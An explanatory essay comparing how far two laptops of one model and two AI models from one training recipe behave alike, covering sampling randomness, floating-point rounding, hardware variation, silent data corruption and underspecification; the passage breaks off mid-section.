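# Do machines built to the same specification behave the same? Two laptops and two trained AI models

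## What "identical" means for two laptops and for two trained models

A laptop manufacturer specifies the whole product in advance, down to the circuit board and the screws, and the factory builds every unit to that specification and tests it against limits. Engineers therefore expect two laptops of the same model to behave alike, and for most purposes they do. The developers of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the one behind a chatbot, instead write a procedure for learning from data, run it on a large number of processors, and keep the result. Nobody specifies the finished model in advance. Whether a second run would produce a model that behaves like the first depends on what the two models have in common and how closely their behaviour has to match, and people use the word "identical" loosely on both points.

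### Two laptops, new and a month old

Suppose an office buys two laptops of the same model and starts them side by side. The factory copied the same disk image, a file containing a complete operating system, onto both drives. The chips differ slightly. *Snowflakes at the Edge* (2021), a study of small computer boards, reports variation between nominally identical boards.

Some of the data in a disk image should also be made to differ between machines. Microsoft's *Generalize a Windows installation* tells administrators to remove computer-specific information, such as the original machine's security identifier, from an image before copying it to new PCs, even PCs with similar hardware. systemd, the project behind the software that starts up many Linux computers, gives similar advice. It also tells image builders to delete the stored random seed, an item that matters for AI as well. The seed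 is the data from which a computer starts its random-number generator, and machines that share it may produce "random" data that are too much alike.

After a month the two laptops differ more. They hold different files, one battery has been through more charging cycles, and their software may differ even where the version numbers match. Microsoft turns on new features gradually, on some devices before others, according to its *Windows configuration updates*. In a forum thread, *edge same version different features*, one user complained that of three computers with the same version of Windows and of the Edge browser, one had a history button, another had a new download manager, and the third had neither but could make QR codes. Someone explained in reply that releasing features in stages keeps a new bug from reaching everyone at once.

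Few owners would conclude from such differences that they had bought different products. They expect the two laptops to run the same programs and have about the same battery life, and the laptops still do.

### How training produces a model, and how the model produces text

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers, along with some constants added to the sums, are the network's weights. The architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect, determines the form of the calculation, and the weights determine what it computes.

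Training is the search for useful weights. The program starts with small random weights. It then runs some examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps a very large number of times. The training recipe consists of the architecture, the data, the code and the settings. Executing the recipe once is called a training run, and it produces one set of weights.

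Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, lists several sources of randomness in a training run: the random starting weights, the random division and shuffling of the data, and dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. But computers usually generate random numbers by fixed arithmetic, so the starting number, called the random seed, determines the whole sequence. In Raschka's example, setting the seed to 123 gives the network the same small random starting weights every time.

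Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary, the model scores how well that token would continue the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a separate routine picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

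Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a case with only four possible tokens, each standing for an action that a customer-support system might take. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and T is the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks. The scores in the example stay the same throughout, and only the temperature changes:

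| Possible next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Sampling means picking a token at random according to these probabilities. At T = 1, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.637, the program picks "look up the order"; if it is from 0.637 up to 0.839, the program picks "escalate the case", and so on. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs usually treat it as a special case and always pick the most likely token.

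A chatbot can therefore answer the same question in two ways even though the model has not changed. But sampled text can be repeated exactly. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads GPT-2, a small language model, twice and gives each copy its own random-number generator, started from the same seed. On an ordinary processor, with matching software versions, the two copies should write the same 40 tokens. At each step, both copies compute the same probabilities from the same text, and the same random draw then picks the same token, so the texts still match at the next step.

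### Which pair of AI models resembles the two laptops

For laptops, "model" means a product line, which may include millions of units, while in AI it usually means one set of weights. *Choosing a model*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, described models with the same snapshot date as "identical across all platforms". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* is more precise about what stays constant. Each model ID stands for one fixed set of weights, and an updated version gets a new ID. But the software around the weights, including the sampling code and the filters for unsafe content, can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

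Two laptops built from the same design are more like two copies of one model's weights than like two training runs. A company that serves one AI model to many customers loads the same weights onto many machines, much as a factory builds many laptops from a finished design. A second training run is more like having the engineers design the laptop again from the original brief, with the same budget and methods. The new laptop might well satisfy the brief, but nobody would count on it having the same hinge or the same faults.

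The comparison between laptops and AI models is rough because a copy of a model's weights can match the original in every stored digit, while no factory can make two chips that similar.

### Five degrees of sameness

There are at least five degrees of sameness between "both do the same job" and "everything is the same." The pairs lower in the table share more.

| What the two AI models share | What can still differ | Nearest case among laptops |
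|---|---|---|
| Specification: a statement of what the model must do | Architecture, data, size, weights, and any behaviour the statement leaves open | Two brands that both meet one buyer's list of requirements |
| Training recipe | Starting weights, order of the data, other random choices, and so the final weights | One team that designs a product twice from the same brief |
| Training recipe and random seed | Rounding during training, if the processor, the software release or the choice of algorithm changes, and so possibly the final weights | No close counterpart |
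| Weights | Surrounding software, hardware, numerical precision, temperature, instructions, random draws | Two units of one design, a month old |
| Weights, software, hardware and input | Random draws, unless the sampling seed is also the same; the order of additions, if it depends on other work the machine is doing | Two new units that run the same program on the same file |

Training runs with the same seed can still differ, as in the third row, because the seed controls only the randomness that comes from the random-number generator. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a page of documentation for a widely used neural-network library, warns that completely reproducible results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms, and that an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (GPU) may give different results even with identical seeds. Results can also vary between runs on one machine.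 An optional feature times several methods for the same operation and uses the fastest, and because the timings fluctuate, it may choose a different method in the next run. The methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently, and Raschka notes that such differences can accumulate until training produces slightly different weights. PyTorch has settings that enforce repeatable methods where these exist, but they often reduce speed.

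If two copies of the same trained weights behave differently, the difference comes from how they are run. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, varied the hardware, software and numerical precision used to run language models and measured when the outputs diverged.

In the case in the last row, outputs often differ even when the seed is fixed too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. A server usually processes requests from several customers in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore the output. Someone who sends the same question twice has no control over what other people are sending at that moment. Whether the two runs had "the same input" depends on whether those other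 requests count as part of the input.

### Three standards for "behaves identically"

The strictest standard is bitwise identity, which means the two outputs agree in every stored digit. It is easy to state and check. Two new laptops that run the same spreadsheet program on the same file will normally meet it, which is probably one reason people expect so much of computers.

Engineers more often ask for agreement within a stated tolerance. Two batteries pass if each holds its rated charge to within so many percent. For numerical software, a common test accepts two results a and b if

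|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. With atol at zero and rtol at 0.001, the results 1,000.5 and 1,000 count as the same. Somebody has to choose the limits, and a programmer can always widen them until a failing test passes, a habit that Thinking Machines criticises because the difference may come from a real bug.

Tolerances also work better for numbers than for text. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when the two top-scoring tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the scores can switch which one ranks first, and the rest of the model's text then follows from a different word. Two sets of scores that agree within any sensible tolerance can therefore lead to different answers.

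Under the loosest standard, two machines are identical if they behave the same on average over many inputs. This standard suits systems whose surroundings change between runs. For AI agents, which take actions such as querying a database or issuing a refund, Hydari and Iqbal recommend measuring success rates and kinds of failure over many runs. But two models with the same average can still differ on many individual inputs. If each answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, they may give the same wrong answers to the same 100 questions, or they may fail on two separate sets of 100. In the second case, they give different answers to 200 questions, or 20 percent, despite having the same score. That difference matters more to a customer who asks one of those 200 questions than to someone who picks a model by its score.

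### How one computer gets two sums from the same numbers

It may seem odd that bitwise identity should ever fail in a digital machine, where the same calculation ought to give the same result. The trouble is that two calculations can be the same in mathematics and different in the computer. Thinking Machines gives an example that anyone can try in the programming language Python, where 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

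| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 | 0 |
| 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) | 0.1 |

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of digits and a scale. With only three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, needs five. Python's usual format holds about 16 decimal digits, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), but writing out 1e20 + 0.1 exactly would take 22. The computer therefore rounds this sum to 1e20, and subtracting 1e20 leaves 0. In the second calculation, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1.

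The differences are usually far smaller than this. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them after each shuffle. It got 102 different sums, all within one ten-quadrillionth of zero.

Adding the same numbers in the same order and by the same method gives the same result every time. When Thinking Machines had a GPU repeat one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, all the results were bitwise identical. Results differ only when the order or method of calculation changes, which a different processor can cause. In the PyTorch forum thread *Reproducibility and floating point arithmetics with(out) AVX512*, a user describes running the same code and libraries on two computers, only one of which had a certain set of fast arithmetic instructions. The two computers still gave different results after the user told the software not to use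 those instructions.

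## Measurements of manufactured units of one design

### Why engineers expect units to match

People began to expect two machines of one model to behave alike only fairly recently. Eighteenth-century gunsmiths filed each part of a musket lock until it fitted the parts around it, so a part from one lock seldom fitted another. In 1785 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, visited the French gunsmith Honoré Blanc and wrote home that he had assembled several locks himself from parts picked at random.

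Interchangeable parts can differ slightly in size. Each dimension on an engineering drawing has a tolerance, the amount by which a part may depart from the stated size. If a drawing specifies a shaft 10.00 mm across and a hole 10.03 mm across, each give or take 0.01 mm, the thickest acceptable shaft measures 10.01 mm and the narrowest acceptable hole 10.02 mm, so any acceptable shaft fits any acceptable hole. The gap can range from 0.01 to 0.05 mm, and the designer has to make sure that the machine works at both extremes.

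Chip makers can't rework individual transistors, so they handle variation in other ways. *Snowflakes at the Edge* mentions two, guardbands and sorting. A guardband is a safety margin. For example, a chip that ran correctly at 3.2 GHz in testing might be sold as a 3.0 GHz chip. Makers also sort finished chips into classes by measured quality and label the classes differently. Two laptops with "the same" processor therefore contain chips that met the same minimum, and one may have exceeded it by more than the other.

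Regulators rely on similar reasoning when they approve a type of product. A few tested units can represent the others because the design is fixed and somebody checks the production process. A laboratory tests a sample, and the authority then requires the manufacturer to keep production in line with it. European car regulation calls this requirement "conformity of production". In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission applies a similar system to radio equipment, including the Wi-Fi transmitter in a laptop. Its rules count units as identical if they match "within the variation that can be expected to arise" from mass production.

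### How a leaky chip becomes a slow one

The power that a processor draws is roughly

P ≈ C × V² × f + V × I

where f is the clock frequency, V the supply voltage, C the electrical capacitance that the chip charges and discharges in each cycle, and I the leakage current, which flows even through transistors that are switched off. Small differences in manufacturing give each chip its own leakage current and its own highest attainable clock frequency.

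Take two chips with a power limit of 120 watts, and suppose that at a fixed voltage each needs 40 watts of switching power per gigahertz. If one chip loses 20 watts to leakage, it has 100 watts left and can run at 2.5 GHz. If the other loses 28 watts, it has 92 watts left and can run at only 2.3 GHz, which makes it 8 percent slower. With both clocks fixed at 2.0 GHz, the two chips would be equally fast, but one would draw 100 watts and the other 108. (Real chips lower the voltage along with the frequency, so the exact gap would differ.)

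Both outcomes occurred on one supercomputer in Dresden, which contained two generations of Intel processors. In *The Shift from Processor Power Consumption to Performance Variations* (2018), Schuchart, Hackenberg and colleagues ran LINPACK, a program that solves large systems of equations, ten times on each processor. They recorded the median speed in GFlop/s, or billions of arithmetic operations per second.

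| | 412 Sandy Bridge processors | 1,144 Haswell processors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 148 GFlop/s | 380 GFlop/s |
| Standard deviation of speed | 0.6 GFlop/s (0.4%) | 8 GFlop/s (2.1%) |
| Mean power | 129 W | 119.6 W |
| Standard deviation of power | 2.35 W (1.8%) | 0.4 W (0.3%) |

The older Sandy Bridge chips held their clock frequency and differed in how much power they drew. The newer Haswell chips slowed down as needed to stay within 120 watts, so they drew almost the same power and differed in speed, from 355 to 400 GFlop/s. When the researchers lowered the Haswell clocks to 2.1 GHz, the frequency that Intel guarantees for this kind of work, the differences in speed shrank. Only the clock setting had changed, which is good evidence that the power limit caused the spread. Part of the spread could still come from the power meters built into the Haswell chips, because a meter that reads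 slightly high makes its chip slow down too early.

### How far apart the units are

Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training AI models, also vary from unit to unit. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 18,800 hours of measurements from five large computing centres, covering over 90 percent of the GPUs in each. The GPUs within each centre were all the same model, but their performance varied by 8 percent on average. That percentage is the width of the normal range divided by the median, and it excludes outliers. Some outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU to multiply the same matrices.

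Variation depended heavily on the task. On one of the clusters, it was 22 percent for training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that keeps the arithmetic units busy, and about 1 percent for PageRank, a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory. A chip that is waiting for data seldom reaches its power limit, so it rarely needs to slow down. The researchers had confirmed that every GPU on the same cluster was set to a maximum of 1,530 MHz, but the GPUs ran at 1,300 to 1,440 MHz during matrix multiplication. A GPU's clock frequency predicted its running time almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.97), much better than its temperature did.

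In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat smaller spread in more recent machines. They tested three clusters in Erlangen, Germany, repeatedly for more than a year, using the same compiled programs throughout. On 992 machines with identical specifications, speed on a LINPACK test varied by up to 5 percent. The two machines they examined more closely each varied by less than 1 percent, and the one that drew more power was consistently a little slower. Most of the variation therefore comes from lasting differences between units. The 5 percent is not directly comparable with the 8 percent from the earlier GPU study, because they measured the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which is a narrower range.

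The researchers also compared two groups of machines with the same model of processor. One group ran about 10 degrees hotter but was slightly faster. Heat should make a processor slow down, and the researchers could not explain the result.

Units of one design can differ even when their clock frequencies are fixed. For *Snowflakes at the Edge*, researchers at the University of British Columbia timed several image-recognition networks on 13 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier boards, small computers for running AI models outside data centres. To remove as many differences as they could, they set the clock frequencies by hand, installed the same software, ran the fans at full speed and kept the boards in one rack. In comparisons between pairs of boards, running times still differed by more than chance would explain in about 77 percent of cases, and power consumption in about 99 percent.

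With 100 timings per board, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. Most running times were within 5 percent of the average across boards, though for some networks they ranged from 10 percent below it to 20 percent above. Most power readings were within 10 percent. The researchers wanted to predict how long a calculation would take on any board of this model, and the differences made this harder. Measuring several boards instead of one cut their prediction errors by 20 to 80 percent.

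How a laptop is used affects its speed much more than differences of this size. In Digital Trends' *What makes identical processors perform differently?*, a reviewer tested one HP laptop under varying conditions. The power-saving setting cut its speed by over 20 percent, unplugging it by 30 to 40 percent, and placing it above a heater by a little more than 10 percent. Comparing a plugged-in laptop with an unplugged one of the same model therefore reveals very little about manufacturing.

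### Different speeds, same answers

All these measurements are of chip speed and power use. A slower clock delays each addition without changing the sum. Digital circuits treat any voltage above a certain level as a 1 and any voltage below a lower level as a 0. Each stage restores the signal to a clean high or low before passing it on, so small physical differences between two chips disappear at every step instead of building up.

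*Stronger Cryptography For Every Device, Everywhere* (Roig, 2018) proposes generating random numbers from variations in how long a processor takes to repeat the same calculation. Roig's short program adds the same two integers five million times, records how long that took, and repeats the process until it has 256 timings. The timings vary unpredictably, even on one machine, although the sum is always the same. Roig cites a survey of 4,000 processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which found no two with identical performance, as evidence that an attacker could not reproduce the timings by buying the same model of processor.

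Timing can affect an answer indirectly. If a program divides a sum among several processors and adds the partial results as they arrive, a slow chip can change the order of addition and therefore the rounding. A programmer can prevent this by fixing the order, even if the chips run at different speeds.

### Processors that silently compute wrong results

A small number of chips give wrong answers even though the program finishes normally and no error message appears. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Google's *Silent Data Corruption*, a notice to its cloud customers, gives the example of a processor that computes 1 + 1 = 3.

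*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) made the problem widely known. A core is one of several processing units on a chip. Google engineers found a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines, which worked properly most of the time but occasionally miscalculated. According to a talk quoted in Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?*, one of these cores encrypted data incorrectly, and only the same core could decrypt it. Testing that core by having it encrypt and then decrypt a file would not have revealed the fault.

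Facebook, now Meta, reported a similar rate. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the University of Athens and Meta, puts the defect rate reported by large data-centre operators at one processor in 1,000. Alibaba's figure is lower, at 361 per million, according to Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*.

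The most detailed published figures come from Google. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. Across 11 computing platforms, the count ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer generations. The true numbers are probably higher, because the count includes only chips that a test has caught.

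A chip of this kind can pass many tests before it fails one. In Google's tests, the median faulty processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 50 days. Whether an error appears can depend on the voltage, the temperature and what the chip was doing just before. Factories usually test each chip for a few minutes at most. Google tested one type of server for several days before putting it to work, but caught only 12 percent of the defective machines that were eventually found. Meta (2022) recommends testing during maintenance and alongside live work.

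GPUs used to train AI models have the same problem. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 GPUs from the Chinese company ByteDance that had produced wrong results without reporting an error. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective devices, because some failed only on particular data. In one incident, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The model's error jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and then jumped again in later runs at different steps. An engineer could easily have mistaken this for ordinary variation between training runs.

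ByteDance now looks for the faulty device by giving two copies of a model the same data and matching every other source of variation, including the random seeds and the order in which processors combine their results. On healthy hardware, the two copies should agree in every digit, so any mismatch indicates a defective chip.

A chip that passes such a test when new can still fail later. Only a quarter of the ByteDance faults appeared in testing before deployment, and 40 percent surfaced around a year after it. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to gradual wear from heavy use. Mitra and colleagues also find chips that fail after passing the original tests, but attribute the failures to manufacturing defects that worsen early in a chip's life, long before normal ageing should matter. The disagreement is hard to settle because the evidence is limited to 23 GPUs from one company on one side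 and few fully diagnosed chips on the other.

These rates come from data-centre chips, and the rates for laptops may be higher or lower. If one laptop processor in 1,000 had such a defect, two picked at random would both be free of it 99.8 percent of the time. At that rate, the engineer's expectation would hold for nearly every pair of laptops but not for a fleet of 100,000, which would contain about 100 processors that sometimes calculate incorrectly.

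### Twenty-seven programs written from one specification

Everything so far concerns copies of a finished design. The classic experiment on programs written separately from the same specification is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). It tested N-version programming, a method meant to make software safer, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer is used. The method works best if the versions fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both should fail on only one input in a million.

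Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program entered the experiment after passing 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their outputs with a separate reference program's.

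Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and even the worst was right on more than 99 percent. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs, a tenth of the actual number.

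If Knight and Leveson had installed one of the programs on 27 sound computers, all 27 would have failed on exactly the same inputs. The separately written programs shared some failures, far more than chance would explain, but other failures occurred in only one program. Any two of them agreed on at least 98 percent of the inputs. That figure depends on the specification, which determined the right answer for every input, so two programs could differ only where at least one was wrong. A chatbot's specification leaves most of the wording of an answer open, so two chatbots can differ without either being wrong.

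Why would people who never spoke to each other make mistakes in the same places? Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered an explanation a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985): some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. For two programs written separately, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is

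E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how unevenly the difficulty is spread. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, with a 10 percent chance of failure on each, and the rest are never a problem. A program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. Independence would predict a joint failure on one input in a million, but the formula gives one in 10,000. The two figures agree only if every input is equally difficult.

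In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant found that several of the student programmers had mishandled the same awkward cases in geometry. They concluded that minor changes to how the students worked would have made little difference to the shared failures.

The 1986 result drew strong criticism, above all from Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had pioneered N-version programming. He and his colleagues objected that the students' development process was not rigorous enough and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They reported very few shared faults in their own experiment, in which teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had tested only whether failures were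 independent and had never claimed that voting among versions was useless. They added that other experiments had also found programs that failed together.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question. An engineer who multiplies failure rates together needs the faults to be unrelated, and reducing their number doesn't ensure that. More careful development might well have removed many of the faults, though, and nobody should expect the same tenfold excess in professional software.

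## Theory: why one training recipe can yield different models

### Turing's clicking wheel

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) explained why a digital computer should be more predictable than most of the physical world. Shifting a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre, he wrote, might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A computer doesn't magnify small errors like this because it belongs to a class he called discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. If the wheel stops slightly out of place, the next click still takes it to the next position. Anyone who knows where the wheel is now and what the lever will do can predict every later position.

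Turing admitted that no machine is strictly discrete-state, since everything moves continuously. Digital circuits come close because they restore the signal to a clear 0 or 1 at every stage. His argument therefore supports the conclusion that two working computers of the same design, starting in the same state and receiving the same inputs, will pass through the same states and give the same outputs.

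But the guarantee covers only errors too small to change the state. Two machines that differ in just the last digit of one stored number are in different states, and they may or may not stay close. For example, a program might repeatedly multiply a number by ten and drop the digits before the decimal point. If one computer starts from 0.12345678 and another from 0.12345679, after seven steps they have 0.8 and 0.9. The gap has grown from a hundred-millionth to a tenth, although neither computer has made a mistake. During training, adding numbers in a different order can produce a last-digit difference like this, for the same reason that 0.1 and 1e20 gave two different sums.

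Turing also wanted his definition of a machine to include machines whose builders can't properly describe how they work, because they used a largely experimental method. A trained neural network fits this description fairly well.

### Training as a repeated step

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write training as a single step applied over and over. If θ (theta) stands for the full list of weights and n for the number of steps, then

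θₙ = F(… F(F(θ₀; ξ₁); ξ₂) …; ξₙ)

F is one training step, which slightly adjusts the current weights. The training recipe determines F. The starting weights, θ₀, are random for a new model, or the weights of an existing model if the developers are training it further. Each ξ (xi) covers whatever else affects one step: which examples come up, any random alterations to them, which units dropout switches off, and how the hardware rounds. Two runs with the same F, the same θ₀ and the same ξ at every step end with bitwise identical weights. A shared random seed fixes θ₀ and most of each ξ, but not the rounding.

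What happens to a small difference depends on F, as a model with a single weight w can show. The model multiplies its input by w and then by w again, and the aim of training is for it to return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, let the error be (w² − 1)²/4. With a step size of 0.1, each training step replaces w with

w + 0.1 × (w − w³)

Suppose one run starts at w = 0.001 and another at w = −0.001. Near zero, each step moves w about 10 percent farther from zero, so the runs separate, and after 100 steps one is at about 1 and the other at about −1. If two runs start at 0.9 and 1.1, each step closes about a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, and both end there. Whether the rule magnifies or removes a difference between runs therefore depends on where they start.

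Large networks also seem to have both kinds of region. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the very start of training could lead to a different solution, while later changes had much less effect. But the distance between the two runs didn't grow exponentially, as it would in the simplest mathematical models of chaos.

### Different weights that compute the same function

In the one-weight model, the two diverging runs end up with different weights but the same behaviour, because multiplying by −1 twice also returns the input unchanged. Real networks have many more such symmetries, and the best known comes from the order of the neurons.

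Networks A and B below each have one input, x, and two hidden neurons, which are units between the input and the output. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies that number by its outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of its two neurons' results. Network B is network A with its neurons swapped.

| | Neuron 1 (incoming, outgoing) | Neuron 2 (incoming, outgoing) | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
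|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 2 | −1, 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Network B | −1, 5 | 1, 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 3.5 | 0, 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

A and B give the same output for every input even though all four weights differ, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. With more neurons, reordering can change the output, but only through rounding. A layer of 20 neurons can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so a large distance between two sets of weights is poor evidence that the models behave differently.

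The last row of the table shows that averaging the weights of A and B produces a network that fails completely, even if A and B both work perfectly. Researchers call the rise in error along the straight line between two sets of weights a loss barrier, and they often use it to judge whether two runs reached the same solution. Here the barrier is high even though the two networks compute the same function, so a fair comparison requires reordering the neurons first.

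Kwok and colleagues doubt that networks from different runs differ only in the order of their neurons, which would be a harmless difference. They took pairs of networks that had diverged after a tiny change and searched for a reordering that would align each pair. The reordering did not lower the barriers at all. A better search might find a suitable order, but the same method partly succeeds on networks that started from unrelated random weights, where the task ought to be harder.

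### Models that score the same and behave differently

Two runs can also learn different functions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the kind they learned from. Developers usually test a finished model on such data, so the test can't distinguish these models. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, then determine which one the developer gets.

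Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The standard equations contain two unknowns: β, the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts determine that rate but not β and D separately.

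Suppose the rate is 0.2. Then β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit the data, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. With the first pair, the equations predict a peak at which 30 percent of the population is infected at once. With the second, the peak is below 5 percent. D'Amour and colleagues show two forecasts that fit the early data equally well but have peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which forecast the fitting program produced depended on the value of D from which it started its search.

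They found the same thing in real genetic data. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so a model that predicts a medical trait can use one variant as a stand-in for another. The researchers built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure using different stand-ins. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their results varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. A model's ranking in one group was only weakly correlated with its ranking in the other (0.135).

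Changing only the random seed is enough to make the same training recipe produce a different neural network. D'Amour and colleagues trained the image-recognition network ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the seed. The resulting models averaged 75.9 percent correct on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On corrupted photographs that people can still recognise, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, according to *Facing Failure to Generalize*, a summary of the research.

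D'Amour and colleagues also give a mathematical result for a simplified network, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer learns. In the limit of very large networks and data sets, any two such networks have the same error on ordinary data. But for each network, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. The shift has to be tailored to a particular network, so we can't tell from this result how often ordinary use would expose such a weakness.

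Some faults do recur in every run. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so any run that learned the data well would probably use them, and all the runs would then do badly on unmarked skin. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's 27 programs shared failures because some inputs were hard for all the programmers. Two runs of one recipe should therefore share the faults that come from the data but differ in behaviour that the data don't determine.

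### Would perfect models agree?

There is a simple argument that training should bring models together. For each token in its training text, a language model pays a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave that token. Training lowers the average penalty, or loss, which can be split into two parts:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here p gives the true probabilities of the next token in this kind of text. H(p) is the uncertainty that no model can remove, and KL(p‖q) measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities, q, and the true ones, which is zero only if they are equal. Two models that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore give the same probabilities after every text that can occur in the data, whatever their seeds or architectures.

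Real models don't quite reach that minimum, and even models close to it can make different predictions. Suppose that a certain question is followed by "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, but a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent and one that gives it 79 percent both have a loss of 0.63. At temperature zero, both would still answer "yes", but if the true split were nearly even, two models with equal losses could give opposite answers. The argument also doesn't constrain what models predict for texts that never occur in the data.

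Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks' representations, the lists of numbers they compute internally for each input, become more alike as the networks grow larger and more capable, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They reason that pictures and text both record the same world, and that the networks are all approaching one statistical model of it.

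Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect different models to converge on similar representations. A network that must do many tasks has fewer possible solutions than one that must do only a few. If there is a best solution, a larger network has a better chance of getting near it. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, even though a large network could fit its data in more complicated ways.

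To test the idea, they used Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they listed the pictures with the most similar representations in a vision model. They made the same kind of list for its caption in a language model, then counted the matches between the two lists. Better language models had more matches with vision models, but the score, the average fraction of each list that matched, reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is fewer than two matches per list of ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance on a sample of 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong or weak agreement.

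They also concede that a picture can't convey some things a sentence can, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", so vision and language models may never fully converge. That objection hardly applies to two runs of one recipe, because both learn from the same data. If models converge at all, two such runs should be among the most likely to do so.

### How much of the likeness comes from the measurement

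Follow-up work in 2025 mostly extended the hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), for example, uses the hypothesis to predict that if the brain shares the ideal representation, whatever brings models closer to that representation should also bring them closer to recorded brain activity. Several papers from 2026 are more critical.

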